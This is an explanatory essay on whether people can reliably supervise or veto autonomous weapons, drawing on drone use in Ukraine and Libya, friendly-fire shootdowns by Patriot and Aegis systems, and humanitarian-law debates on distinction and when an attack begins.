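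Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that Ukrainian forces were also testing drones in Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza notes that nobody has reported deaths from those attacks. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes an earlier but much less certain case, in which ten Ukrainian drones cut their own communications near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers. If this happened, the designers made the loss of communications part of the attack. The claim comes from one Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it.

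### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The United Nations Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored the arms embargo, had made a similar claim in March 2021. It reported that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down soldiers and supply convoys of the commander Khalifa Haftar the year before, as they retreated from forces of the Tripoli government. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target with an explosive charge. The panel said these weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator, and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

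The panel did not identify any attack in which a Kargu-2 had chosen its own target, or anyone killed in such an attack, although many news reports treated its account as the first case of an autonomous weapon killing people. A weapon may have an autonomous mode that its users leave off. The manufacturer, STM, later said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. The panel's report is evidence that the weapon was in Libya and that the panel believed it could attack without a link, but not of how anyone used it there.

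### When the machine is too fast

A weapon can act too fast for its operator to intervene, even when the link and controls both work. Scharre measures the danger by a system's "damage potential", the harm it could do from the start of a failure until someone corrects it. This depends on how destructive the weapon is, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can reach and how fast it fires.

Suppose a gun starts firing at the wrong targets once every five seconds, and its operator needs 20 seconds to understand what is happening and stop it. The gun fires four times before it stops. If engineers double its rate of fire, it fires eight times, even though the operator reacts just as quickly. Scharre makes a similar point about self-driving cars, where a steering wheel gives an inattentive person in dense traffic at highway speed "merely the illusion of control" but may be a real safeguard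 in a slow car with an attentive supervisor.

The drone strikes in Ukraine are slower than this, since a drone may take half a minute or more to reach its target after locking on. Speed is a greater obstacle to intervention in air defence, and it could become one elsewhere if each side automates its response to the other's drones. Small Wars Journal warns of a future battlefield "flash crash", like the sudden market falls that trading algorithms worsen before people can react. No such escalation has occurred in the reported tests.

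### Too many weapons or targets

An operator with enough time to check one strike may not have enough for ten. If she needs 15 seconds per target and ten drones report targets at once, checking them all takes two and a half minutes. If the drones need her approval, most of them have to wait, and their targets may move away. If instead they attack after 30 seconds unless she objects, she checks two targets and the other eight strikes go ahead unchecked.

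Automating the rest of an operator's work makes it more likely that one person will have to run many weapons, because an operator with little to do appears to have attention to spare. *One click from operator* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that in a 2026 combat trial, a Ukrainian interceptor automatically carried out 95% of the process of shooting down a Russian drone. The Fourth Law wants pilots eventually to do no more than launch a drone and mark a point on a map. Ukraine has a strong reason to let one person run many weapons, since Russia has far more soldiers.

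So far, though, this kind of overload is more expected than documented. CSIS found in 2025 that Ukraine had tried swarms, groups of drones that communicate and coordinate their decisions, only in small experiments. A Ukrainian assault near Lyptsi in December 2024 used dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people operated the machines remotely. A swarm would also be harder to understand than the same number of separate drones. Scharre notes that surprising behaviour can emerge when many simple systems coordinate, so an operator who knew how each drone worked might still not foresee what the group would do.

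### Behaviour that gives no warning

Operators may see no reason to intervene because they do not know under what conditions a system fails. Scharre points out that complex systems are usually predictable under normal conditions, but testers cannot try every condition. When F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, the onboard computers in eight of them failed as they crossed the international date line. Testing had not revealed that crossing the line would affect the software.

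The size of modern software makes such surprises hard to rule out. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, which rigorous testing can sometimes reduce to 0.1 to 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at the lower rates it would have 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though many might never have a serious effect.

Neural networks add another difficulty because they learn from examples rather than follow rules a programmer wrote. In a 2015 experiment that Scharre describes, networks that were generally good at recognising objects identified patterns of static and wavy lines as animals and other things with more than 99.6% confidence. In war, the enemy also looks for such errors. Both armies in Ukraine use inflatable tanks and fake artillery, and CSIS reports that developers must keep retraining their software against new deceptions.

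More warnings do not always help operators, as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant showed. The control room had about 2,000 alarms. A repair tag hid the light that would have revealed a closed cooling valve, and a second light failed to show that another valve was stuck open. The operators reacted within seconds but took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. Some of their actions in the meantime were wrong, but Scharre stresses that they were acting on the best information they had.

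### Runaway failure

In a runaway failure, a weapon repeats an error across many strikes, or many identical weapons make the same error, before anyone can intervene. Scharre explains the danger by comparing weapons that hunt enemy radars, supposing that they all share a fault that makes them mistake friendly or civilian objects for their targets.

An aircraft crew fires the HARM missile at a known or likely radar, and the missile flies for about four and a half minutes. If it hits the wrong object, the crew can stop firing. The Harpy searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it is more likely to find a wrong target. Its operators may be unable to recall it, but it can hit only one target. A reusable autonomous drone with several missiles could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out, perhaps over thousands of miles. If the same drone had to request approval for each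 target, a person could stop it after the first mistake.

The danger grows when an army uses many copies of the same weapon. Scharre argues that people make different mistakes, whereas identical machines are likely to share a flaw. If 1,000 weapons each have a 1% chance of hitting the wrong target and their errors are independent, about ten will hit the wrong target, and almost never more than 25. If all the errors come from one shared flaw that a particular condition triggers 1% of the time, usually none will, but occasionally all 1,000 will. The average is ten in both cases, so an average error rate does not measure the risk of disaster.

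People differ less from machines in this respect than Scharre suggests. Soldiers who rely on the same faulty intelligence, or accept the same software's recommendations, can also all make the same mistake. Human approval therefore protects against a shared flaw only if the people approving have other information and are willing to act on it.

Scharre also relied on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". According to this theory, complex systems whose parts affect one another too quickly for people to intervene will eventually have accidents. The theory does not predict how often, so a few years without an accident would be weak evidence against it.

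No well-documented case of a fleet of autonomous weapons failing in this way has emerged since 2016, but civilian software provides a close parallel. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The company withdrew the update in under an hour and a half, but many computers had to be repaired by hand. The incident supports Scharre's claim about shared flaws, though it does not show how likely such a flaw is in a weapon.

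In the war in Ukraine, dozens of manufacturers fit The Fourth Law's module to their drones, so different models can now share a flaw. But most drones with automatic guidance are single-use, and a person picks the target, which limits the harm from each launch. That limit matters less if people launch many drones before learning what the earlier ones hit. Small Wars Journal notes that weapons without a data link may leave no video or operator logs. Russia sent drones without antennas at Zaporizhzhia in waves. With no signal coming back, its forces could easily have missed a fault in one wave before launching the next.

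## What happened in real cases?

The fullest public records of failed handoffs in weapons concern air defences that shot down friendly or civilian aircraft, because air-defence crews usually survive their mistakes and can describe what they saw. A drone that flies without a link may leave investigators little to study. In two of the air-defence cases, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missiles destroyed a British and an American aircraft and killed the three people aboard.

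### Patriot's two modes

Patriot is a ground-based system that the US Army has used since 1984 to shoot down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects, its computer classifies them, and a small crew in a truck-mounted control station supervises the launchers. A battalion headquarters coordinates several of these units, which are called batteries. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator halts it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

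Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, learned from one of its engineers that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. He thought it was reasonable to let a computer fight that battle because the alternative was nuclear destruction. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and objects are harder to classify. Its automatic mode also gave operators few ways to influence the computer's decisions, short of stopping it.

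The Army at first told units not to use Patriot's automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot had to engage Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles too quickly for a person to take part in each step. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army came out of the war confident in the system and then reduced its crews' training and experience. Operational tests showed that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that this information never reached the crews' training. The units' culture instead emphasised "trusting the system without question".

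### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A nearby Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. A symbol on the crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them, according to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

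The computer had classified the track partly by its flight path. Its programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, which made them very broad. A Tornado beginning its descent could meet them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The battery's crew also queried the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which is supposed to answer a coded radio signal automatically. It did not answer, most likely because it had lost power. The cockpit did not display every such failure, so the pilot and navigator probably did not know. A second set of IFF codes, which was unencrypted and used by all coalition aircraft, might have identified the Tornado, but the battery had not loaded them.

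The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have helped them recognise the Tornado. The ministry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working largely cut off from other units, not that the computer fired by itself.

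The crew had about one minute to decide, too little time to obtain the information the battery lacked, and they launched. The missile killed both airmen instantly. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed. But the Army had trained them to engage early, and waiting would have been dangerous if the track had been a real missile.

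US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, but listed those rules and the crew's training among the causes of the shootdown.

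### The order to bring launchers to ready

After the Tornado's loss, Patriot units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a "second look" before each engagement. They got one, but the last human act before a launch was now an order to return launchers to ready, which did not mention firing.

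Shortly after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet back from a bombing raid in central Iraq. In Hawley's account, radar interference had produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion headquarters, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure.

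The interceptor used its own seeker for the last part of its flight. The seeker searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found the Hornet. Hawley believes the crew did not know for certain that they had hit an aircraft.

Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, adds details from unnamed sources. Riggs, a television reporter, had travelled with the battery that fired but left before the shootdown. His sources told him that several batteries were tracking the supposed missile and that the screen showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery itself. The crew had seen many false tracks, but none as convincing. They could have pressed a tab to check whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or the slower speed of an aircraft, but two interceptors launched before anyone did. The crew were euphoric when the screen showed the target destroyed.

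Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). In this version, one battery mistook the Hornet for a missile and alerted the command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then detected the aircraft and concluded that it was under attack. Each report made the other units more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

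The accounts disagree about whether anyone meant to fire. Hawley's version is more convincing on this point because he read documents from the official inquiries, and because Riggs's sources also described an order to ready the launchers that led to an automated launch. Central Command may have called that order a launch order in its summary because it had the same effect. The evidence is less clear on whether the radars were tracking the Hornet or nothing at all. Hawley wrote in 2007 that the system had misclassified the aircraft, but in 2017 that the track was false. According to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

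On either version, the agreement between batteries was weaker evidence than the crews thought, because every battery used the same kind of radar and software. There had also been warnings. Before the invasion, Riggs saw an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst into the battalion's operations centre shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers told him they had nearly shot down a Hornet. A battery in Jordan also had false tracks, but an internal Army report found that nobody had told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

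### Could the director have stopped it?

An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it found that, after the missiles were in the air, he had enough evidence to end the engagement but did not. Hawley called this finding an obvious example of hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an outcome was easier to foresee than it was. He argued that the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do and shared a widespread but mistaken belief that the system was reliable.

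Events at another battery give the board some support. Riggs's sources said that the Hornet flying with White's also began to appear as a ballistic missile on the screens of a crew about 100 miles to the south. That crew had orders to launch, but its officers held fire while they examined the flight data. So people who had time to examine the data could recognize the mistake.

The southern crew had more time, however, and their missiles were still on the launchers. The director had only the seconds between an unexpected launch and the impact to realise what his order had done, doubt a track that several batteries had confirmed, and get the missiles aborted. The board may well have been right that the evidence existed, but a person with his training might not have been able to use it in time. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

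The next day the same battery's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The crew had lost contact with headquarters and had authority to shoot, but Riggs's sources said the crew's commanders no longer trusted the system and held fire. The sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft.

### Two engagements in eleven

Hawley counted 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the invasion. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% were mistakes. With so few engagements, this figure is a poor guide to how often Patriot would err in another war. If each engagement carried the same independent risk, two errors in 11 would be compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 2% to 52%.

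The rate looks much lower as a share of flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the war, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly flight in 20,000. The board judged the missile defence a "substantial success" because none of the nine ballistic missiles caused any damage. But it also found that a largely automatic system suited heavy missile attacks better than a sky full of friendly aircraft.

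Both figures matter because they help determine how often the computer's missile labels are wrong. Suppose, using an invented error rate, that the computer mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, which makes it 99.99% accurate on friendly aircraft. Over 41,000 flights it would raise about four false alarms, alongside nine real missiles. If a crew fired at everything the computer labeled a missile, nearly a third of its targets would be friendly aircraft.

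After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to obtain permission, so this largely took Patriot out of the war, but no more missiles came. The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator's explicit consent to each engagement, as crews had wanted standby to do (*Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Hawley wrote in 2017 that crews in operational tests still made errors like those of 2003, especially when events departed from the script.

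### USS Gettysburg

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. People chose to fire, so the failure lay in the earlier exchange of information between the ship's systems and the crew. The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation in December 2025.

The Gettysburg was responsible for defending the carrier's group against air attack but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it. Its crew took no part in planning that night's strikes on the Houthis, the Yemeni movement attacking ships in the area, and many did not understand when or how the aircraft would return. The Houthis answered the strikes with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected.

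Several sources of information then failed together. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes repeated faults in the ship's IFF and in Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The ship had to reduce its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and a radar aircraft overhead also had problems. As the jets approached, a new watch took over in the combat information centre, the room where the crew directs combat. The new operators did not know the IFF was malfunctioning, according to The Washington Times (2025).

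The jets therefore appeared on the screens as "unknown". The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the crew believed they were anti-ship cruise missiles. Observers on the ship also thought that all friendly aircraft had already landed, so the obvious conclusion was that anything still in the air was hostile. Operators who thought the IFF was working had reason to fear an attack when the friendly label was missing, but they would have learned very little from its absence if they had known that the IFF was broken.

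Marine Corps Times reports that at 11:25 p.m. UTC, the carrier group's legal officer saw friendly tracks where the screen had shown a cruise missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The Gettysburg fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26. The first destroyed a jet whose two crew members had just ejected. The battle watch captain had the authority to order a ceasefire but gave no such order for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. According to TWZ, people did call for a ceasefire, but others ignored the calls or did not hear them.

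The second jet was in danger for much less than the full five minutes, and anyone who wanted to prevent the second launch had about a minute to act. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, investigators concluded that the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the second shot, and that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident.

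Accounts of the second missile differ. The aircrew it was fired at saw its motor burn out and felt their jet shake as it passed one or two plane lengths behind them. AP reports that the ship stopped the missile shortly before impact. Both could be true, because a disabled missile might still have flown past the jet. If the ship did stop it, someone intervened successfully after launch, which the tactical director in Iraq had not managed to do. The ship also tracked a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

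Investigators blamed the captain most. They called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", given all the information available to the ship, and found that his team could not help him regain his grasp of the situation. They also faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), a short summary from U.S. Fleet Forces Command, cites poor joint training, cohesion and backup but does not mention the equipment. But a Navy official told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships too, and the Navy spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the system that links such ships' radars, computers and weapons. Better training might have led the crew to question the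 "unknown" label, but they probably would not have needed to if the equipment had worked.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

Another Aegis cruiser, USS Vincennes, had shot down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed the next seven minutes from the ship's recorded data.

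The airliner was transmitting a civilian IFF code. An operator reported a military code, possibly because his equipment was still pointed at the airport and had picked up another aircraft there. The crew began to treat the track as an Iranian F-14 fighter. They sent radio warnings and received no answer. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but the crew continued to treat it as a fighter. Crew members then reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and gaining speed, although the recorded data showed it climbing throughout. The captain authorised the launch less than four minutes after he first learned of the possible threat.

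Aegis had the altitude right, but the crew reported it wrongly to the captain, so trust in the machine does not explain this mistake. Fogarty attributed the error to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously fit information to the attack they expect. The display made the error easier to make, because the large screens did not show altitude and operators had to read it as a number on a smaller one. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged that the same aircraft was not a threat.

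### Unresolved cases from 2026

A strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The US military was using Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir, to help it strike many targets quickly. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

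Without those findings, Minab remains an alleged handoff failure. If a database still listed the school as a military site, people working without AI could have made the same mistake. To show that the handoff failed, investigators would need to establish what the software recommended, what the person who approved the strike could see, and how long that person had to check the recommendation. The reported warnings may matter because, if confirmed, they would mean that somebody had the right information before the strike.

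Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters in March 2026. Accounts of the cause conflict, so it is not yet clear whether a failed handoff played any part.

### What the cases share

In all four documented shootdowns, the crew was expecting an attack and a track appeared that seemed to fit. Information that could have corrected the mistake was available in the battalion's wider air picture, behind a tab on the screen, or in the ship's own altitude reading, but it either didn't reach the person deciding or was distorted by the time it did. IFF also failed or was misread in every case where investigators described its role. The Patriot and Gettysburg crews treated the lack of a friendly signal as evidence about the aircraft when the fault was in the equipment, and the Vincennes crew attributed the wrong signal to the airliner.

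Requiring a person to approve each shot would not have been enough, because people decided to fire on the Tornado, the Super Hornets and the airliner. Only White's Hornet was shot down by a launch that probably no one intended, and a requirement for explicit consent might have saved him. The crew in southern Iraq and the captain of the Sides made better judgements about aircraft that others took for threats. Both were under less immediate pressure, which suggests that time and distance helped, though two examples are too few to prove it.

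These cases also cannot show how often supervision fails, because investigators write reports about aircraft that crews shoot down but rarely about those that operators spare. Crews may have correctly ignored many false tracks for each one that led to a shootdown like the Tornado's, but there is no public count of them.

Three of the four shootdowns were friendly fire. The Tornado and the two Navy jets were military aircraft with military crews, so shooting them down by mistake did not in itself breach the rule of distinction, which protects civilians. But the errors did not depend on the aircraft being military. A computer that classifies a descending Tornado as a missile might classify a descending airliner the same way, and the crew would have the same minute to question the result. Flight 655 was a civilian object carrying civilians, so the legal question was whether the people who fired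 had done enough to identify their target.

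## Can an attack respect distinction if nobody can correct it after launch?

If nobody can correct an autonomous weapon after launch, the user's judgement at activation has to stay correct until the strike. The rule of distinction applies to attacks, so when it applies depends on when the attack begins.

### When an attack begins

Article 49 of Additional Protocol I counts any act of violence against the enemy as an attack, even one committed in defence, but it does not define when an attack begins or ends. This rarely matters with a rifle. It matters for the invented air-defence battery, because the commander switches on automatic mode at eight in the evening and the computer may fire at midnight. The commander had to judge the attack at eight if it began then, but if it began at midnight, the only human judgement left was the operator's, who had nine seconds to veto it.

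The ICRC considers each time a weapon selects and strikes a particular person or object to be a separate attack, which begins when the weapon is activated. It reasons that only people can make the legal assessments, and only before the weapon starts to select targets by itself. It also cites Amended Protocol II, a 1996 treaty on mines and booby-traps, which applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment someone lays a mine.

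The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a working paper for United Nations talks, argues instead that firing a weapon once might be only part of an attack, and that merely activating one might not be an attack at all. But the practical gap is smaller than this suggests, because the paper explains how a commander can respect distinction when activating a system against rockets that nobody has yet detected. The commander must intend to strike military objectives, and the system must be reliable enough at picking them out. The paper also uses mines as a precedent, but to argue that soldiers can lawfully lay anti-tank mines without having a specific tank in mind.

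Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac describe two ways to decide when an attack begins. One is to ask when a person or object comes into direct danger. That could be when the weapon selects them, when it first identifies them as a possible target, or at activation, when everything in the search area is at risk. The other is to look for the act that triggers the attack, such as laying a mine. For an autonomous weapon, the closest equivalent is activation, except perhaps when the weapon travels some distance before it starts searching. It is also uncertain when an attack ends, which might be when the weapon stops searching, runs out of ammunition or shuts down. If the operator changes the target profile during the mission, a new attack may begin and require a new assessment.

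The answer also depends on whether several strikes by one weapon count as one attack or several. Suppose a drone with six missiles destroys five tanks and a school bus. If the whole flight is one attack, its user can describe it as an attack on tanks that went wrong once. If each strike is an attack, the strike on the bus must be lawful on its own. Additional Protocol I forbids an army to bombard several clearly separate military objectives in a town as if they were one. Boulanin and colleagues found it unsettled whether this rule also stops an army from sending one weapon after several distinct targets without further authorisation.

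An odd consequence of the ICRC's answer is that nobody can know at activation how many attacks have begun, or whether any has, because that depends on what the weapon later strikes. But the ICRC's answer leaves the judgement about an attack to a person who can make it. If the attack began only at the strike, the duty to judge it might arise when no human knew a strike was coming.

### Judging every possible strike in advance

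In the ICRC's view, the commander must make sure at activation that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful. This duty covers the whole area and period in which the weapon is active, whatever triggers the strike, and any changes the commander can reasonably foresee. An airliner diverting to the runway at midnight is probably a foreseeable change for the battery, because the battery is guarding an airfield.

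Nobody can work through every possibility on a busy road over several days. The ICRC accepts that this is possible only when strict limits on the weapon's targets and surroundings leave few outcomes to consider. A Geneva Academy briefing similarly calls for people to limit the area and duration of every attack, so that they can recognise changed circumstances and adjust.

Views differ on how long an advance judgement stays valid. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the dominant view is that the more changeable the surroundings are, and the more likely civilians are to be present, the closer the judgement must be to the strike. Others argue that the duty of constant care requires people to keep assessing the attack throughout. That reading leads towards a duty to be able to cancel the attack.

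Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that a commander's judgement at activation cannot by itself fulfil the duty to verify targets. Sari divides this duty into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and identifying the individual target. Before launch, a commander can study the area, check how well the sensors work and conclude that a certain type of tank is a military objective, but cannot yet identify the tank that the weapon will hit. Sari concludes that the duty continues until someone or something has identified that tank.

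Sari's argument is strongest where both lawful and unlawful targets in the area may fit the weapon's target profile. If everything that could trigger a strike is certain to be military, it matters little which object the weapon selects. Otherwise, part of the verification happens after launch, and the machine has to do it if no person can. That is hard to reconcile with the ICRC's position that people may not delegate legal judgements to machines.

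### Indiscriminate weapons and indiscriminate attacks

A weapon can be unlawful in itself, or someone can use a lawful weapon unlawfully. Customary law prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that users cannot direct them at a specific military objective or cannot limit their effects as the law requires. Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks with such weapons and attacks in which someone could direct the weapon at a specific military objective but does not.

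In *Out of the Loop*, the American military lawyers Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) use the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War to distinguish an unlawful weapon from an unlawful use of a weapon. The missiles were inaccurate, but they were not unlawful in themselves, because Iraq could have used them lawfully against troops in open desert. Firing them at cities was unlawful, even though the cities contained military objectives, because the missiles could not reliably hit any of them. By the same reasoning, Schmitt and Thurnher argue, even an autonomous weapon that cannot tell a tank from a bus may be lawful against a tank formation in a remote desert, provided that its users can keep it there.

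Schmitt and Thurnher consider a weapon indiscriminate by nature only if, given its intended use, it cannot discriminate in any circumstances. The ICRC's test is stricter because it requires the weapon to be capable of lawful use in all its normal or expected circumstances. Both tests depend on the weapon's intended use. Schmitt and Thurnher agree that an anti-personnel weapon intended for cities is unlawful in itself if it cannot distinguish civilians from combatants. The tests seem to give different results for a weapon intended for both deserts and towns but safe only in deserts. Schmitt and Thurnher would restrict where armies use it, while under the ICRC's test it would be unlawful unless its owners gave up the plan to use it in towns.

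Unpredictable weapons can also fail the test. The United States regards a weapon as inherently indiscriminate if its autonomous function randomly engages civilian objects instead of military targets. The ICRC also includes weapons whose output users cannot understand, predict or explain. It considers this likely for weapons that keep learning after activation, and is also concerned about swarms that behave unexpectedly.

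A weapon that passes the test can still be used in an indiscriminate attack. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon programmed to strike a type of troop carrier. Activating it would be indiscriminate if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it, or if the user didn't know what else might trigger it. Schmitt and Thurnher describe a commander who has sensors that can tell military aircraft from civilian ones but leaves them off where airliners may be flying.

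### When discrimination depends on the veto

An unreliable veto can affect the result of these tests, even though none of them mentions one. Its reliability matters when the weapon cannot distinguish targets well enough by itself and civilians may be present. Otherwise, a failed veto does not make the attack indiscriminate. Boulanin and colleagues note that, even for states that see distinction as a technical problem, human supervision may have to compensate for a system's limitations in complex surroundings. The operator is then effectively part of the system that distinguishes targets, and a commander who relies on her has to consider how often her veto will work.

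In the invented example, the operator of a defensive system needed 32 seconds to stop a launch that came after 30. Suppose the system's computer often mistakes airliners for missiles, and its commander activates it near a civil air route because an operator is watching. If the commander knows the timings, the operator's veto does not help to justify the attack, which is as indiscriminate as it would be with nobody at the screen. The weapon might still be lawful over an empty sea. If its makers intended it only for crowded airspace and had no better safeguard, it would probably be indiscriminate by nature under either test.

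The same reasoning applies to a drone whose operator is supposed to reject wrong targets over a radio link. If the army expects jamming, losing the link is a normal circumstance of use, and the drone has to be discriminate without the operator's help. The ICRC requires users to take enemy countermeasures into account. A commander who had good reason to rely on a tested veto that then failed unexpectedly is in a different position, because the rules concern what the commander could foresee.

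### Status that changes after launch

Better sensors can help a weapon mistake fewer buses for tanks, but they help less when the weapon recognises its target correctly and the target's legal status has changed. If an army requisitions a civilian truck to carry soldiers to the front, the truck is a military objective while it is used that way. Once the army returns it, the truck is normally a civilian object again. Its shape, engine heat and perhaps even its route haven't changed, so a weapon searching for that kind of truck may identify it correctly and still attack it unlawfully.

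People can lose or gain protection even faster. A soldier may be a lawful target one moment and hors de combat the next. The ICRC points out that a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and one about to shoulder it can produce similar sensor readings. Wounded soldiers may lie still, gesture incoherently or move towards the enemy for help. The law does not prescribe a single gesture of surrender. Belgium and France treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk.

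Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in the fighting, and whether they are doing so can depend on motive. In the ICRC's example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain remains protected, but one who steals them to help the enemy does not, even though a camera would record the same theft in both cases.

A weapon that cannot recognise surrender may also lead its users to break the rule against denial of quarter, which prohibits fighting on the basis that there shall be no survivors (Brehm 2019, *Targeting people*). The ICRC thinks using such weapons against people, particularly in swarms, could violate this rule because they would probably strike many soldiers who were already out of the fight. This would depend on how an army used them, since one mistaken strike is not a policy of leaving no survivors.

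Schmitt and Thurnher object that critics ask more of machines than of people. Pilots routinely fire at aircraft beyond visual range without seeing what the crews intend, and nobody seriously argues that their missiles are unlawful in themselves. Even pilots who see their target can misidentify it. In 1994 American fighter pilots flew close to two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down.

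These cases show that human recognition is unreliable, but they do not fully resolve the problem that a target's status can change after launch. The pilot chooses a particular aircraft, and the missile arrives within seconds or minutes. An autonomous weapon may search for hours and find a soldier who surrendered after its users made their last decision. Schmitt and Thurnher themselves warn that as more time passes after a person last programs the weapon, the risk of results the commander did not anticipate grows and using the weapon generally becomes less reasonable.

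### Which targets are stable enough?

The ICRC proposes restricting autonomous weapons to targets whose status is unlikely to change. Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, an object can be military by its nature, location, purpose or use. Tanks, warships and military radars are military by nature. A hill may become a military objective because of its location, a bridge because enemy forces are about to cross it, and a hotel because troops are living in it. The ICRC wants a treaty to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature and prohibit using them directly against people.

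It argues that these objects are also easier to recognise. A merchant ship is unlikely to match the profile of a military submarine, but civilians may flee in trucks very similar to those the enemy is using. The limit is a proposal for new law, but the ICRC bases it on existing law. The ICRC thinks it is difficult or impossible for users to ensure that other objects will still be military objectives when the weapon strikes.

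Schmitt and Thurnher apply the full definition of a military objective in Article 52(2) to autonomous weapons, so an army could use one against a requisitioned truck if the attack met the other rules. They would program the weapon to hold fire when doubt about a target exceeds a set threshold. Doubt would rise, for example, if the target were small enough to be a child, and fall if it were firing a weapon. The threshold should match the point at which a reasonable attacker with the same information would hesitate. A machine might even wait to be fired on before responding, because it does not need to protect its own life.

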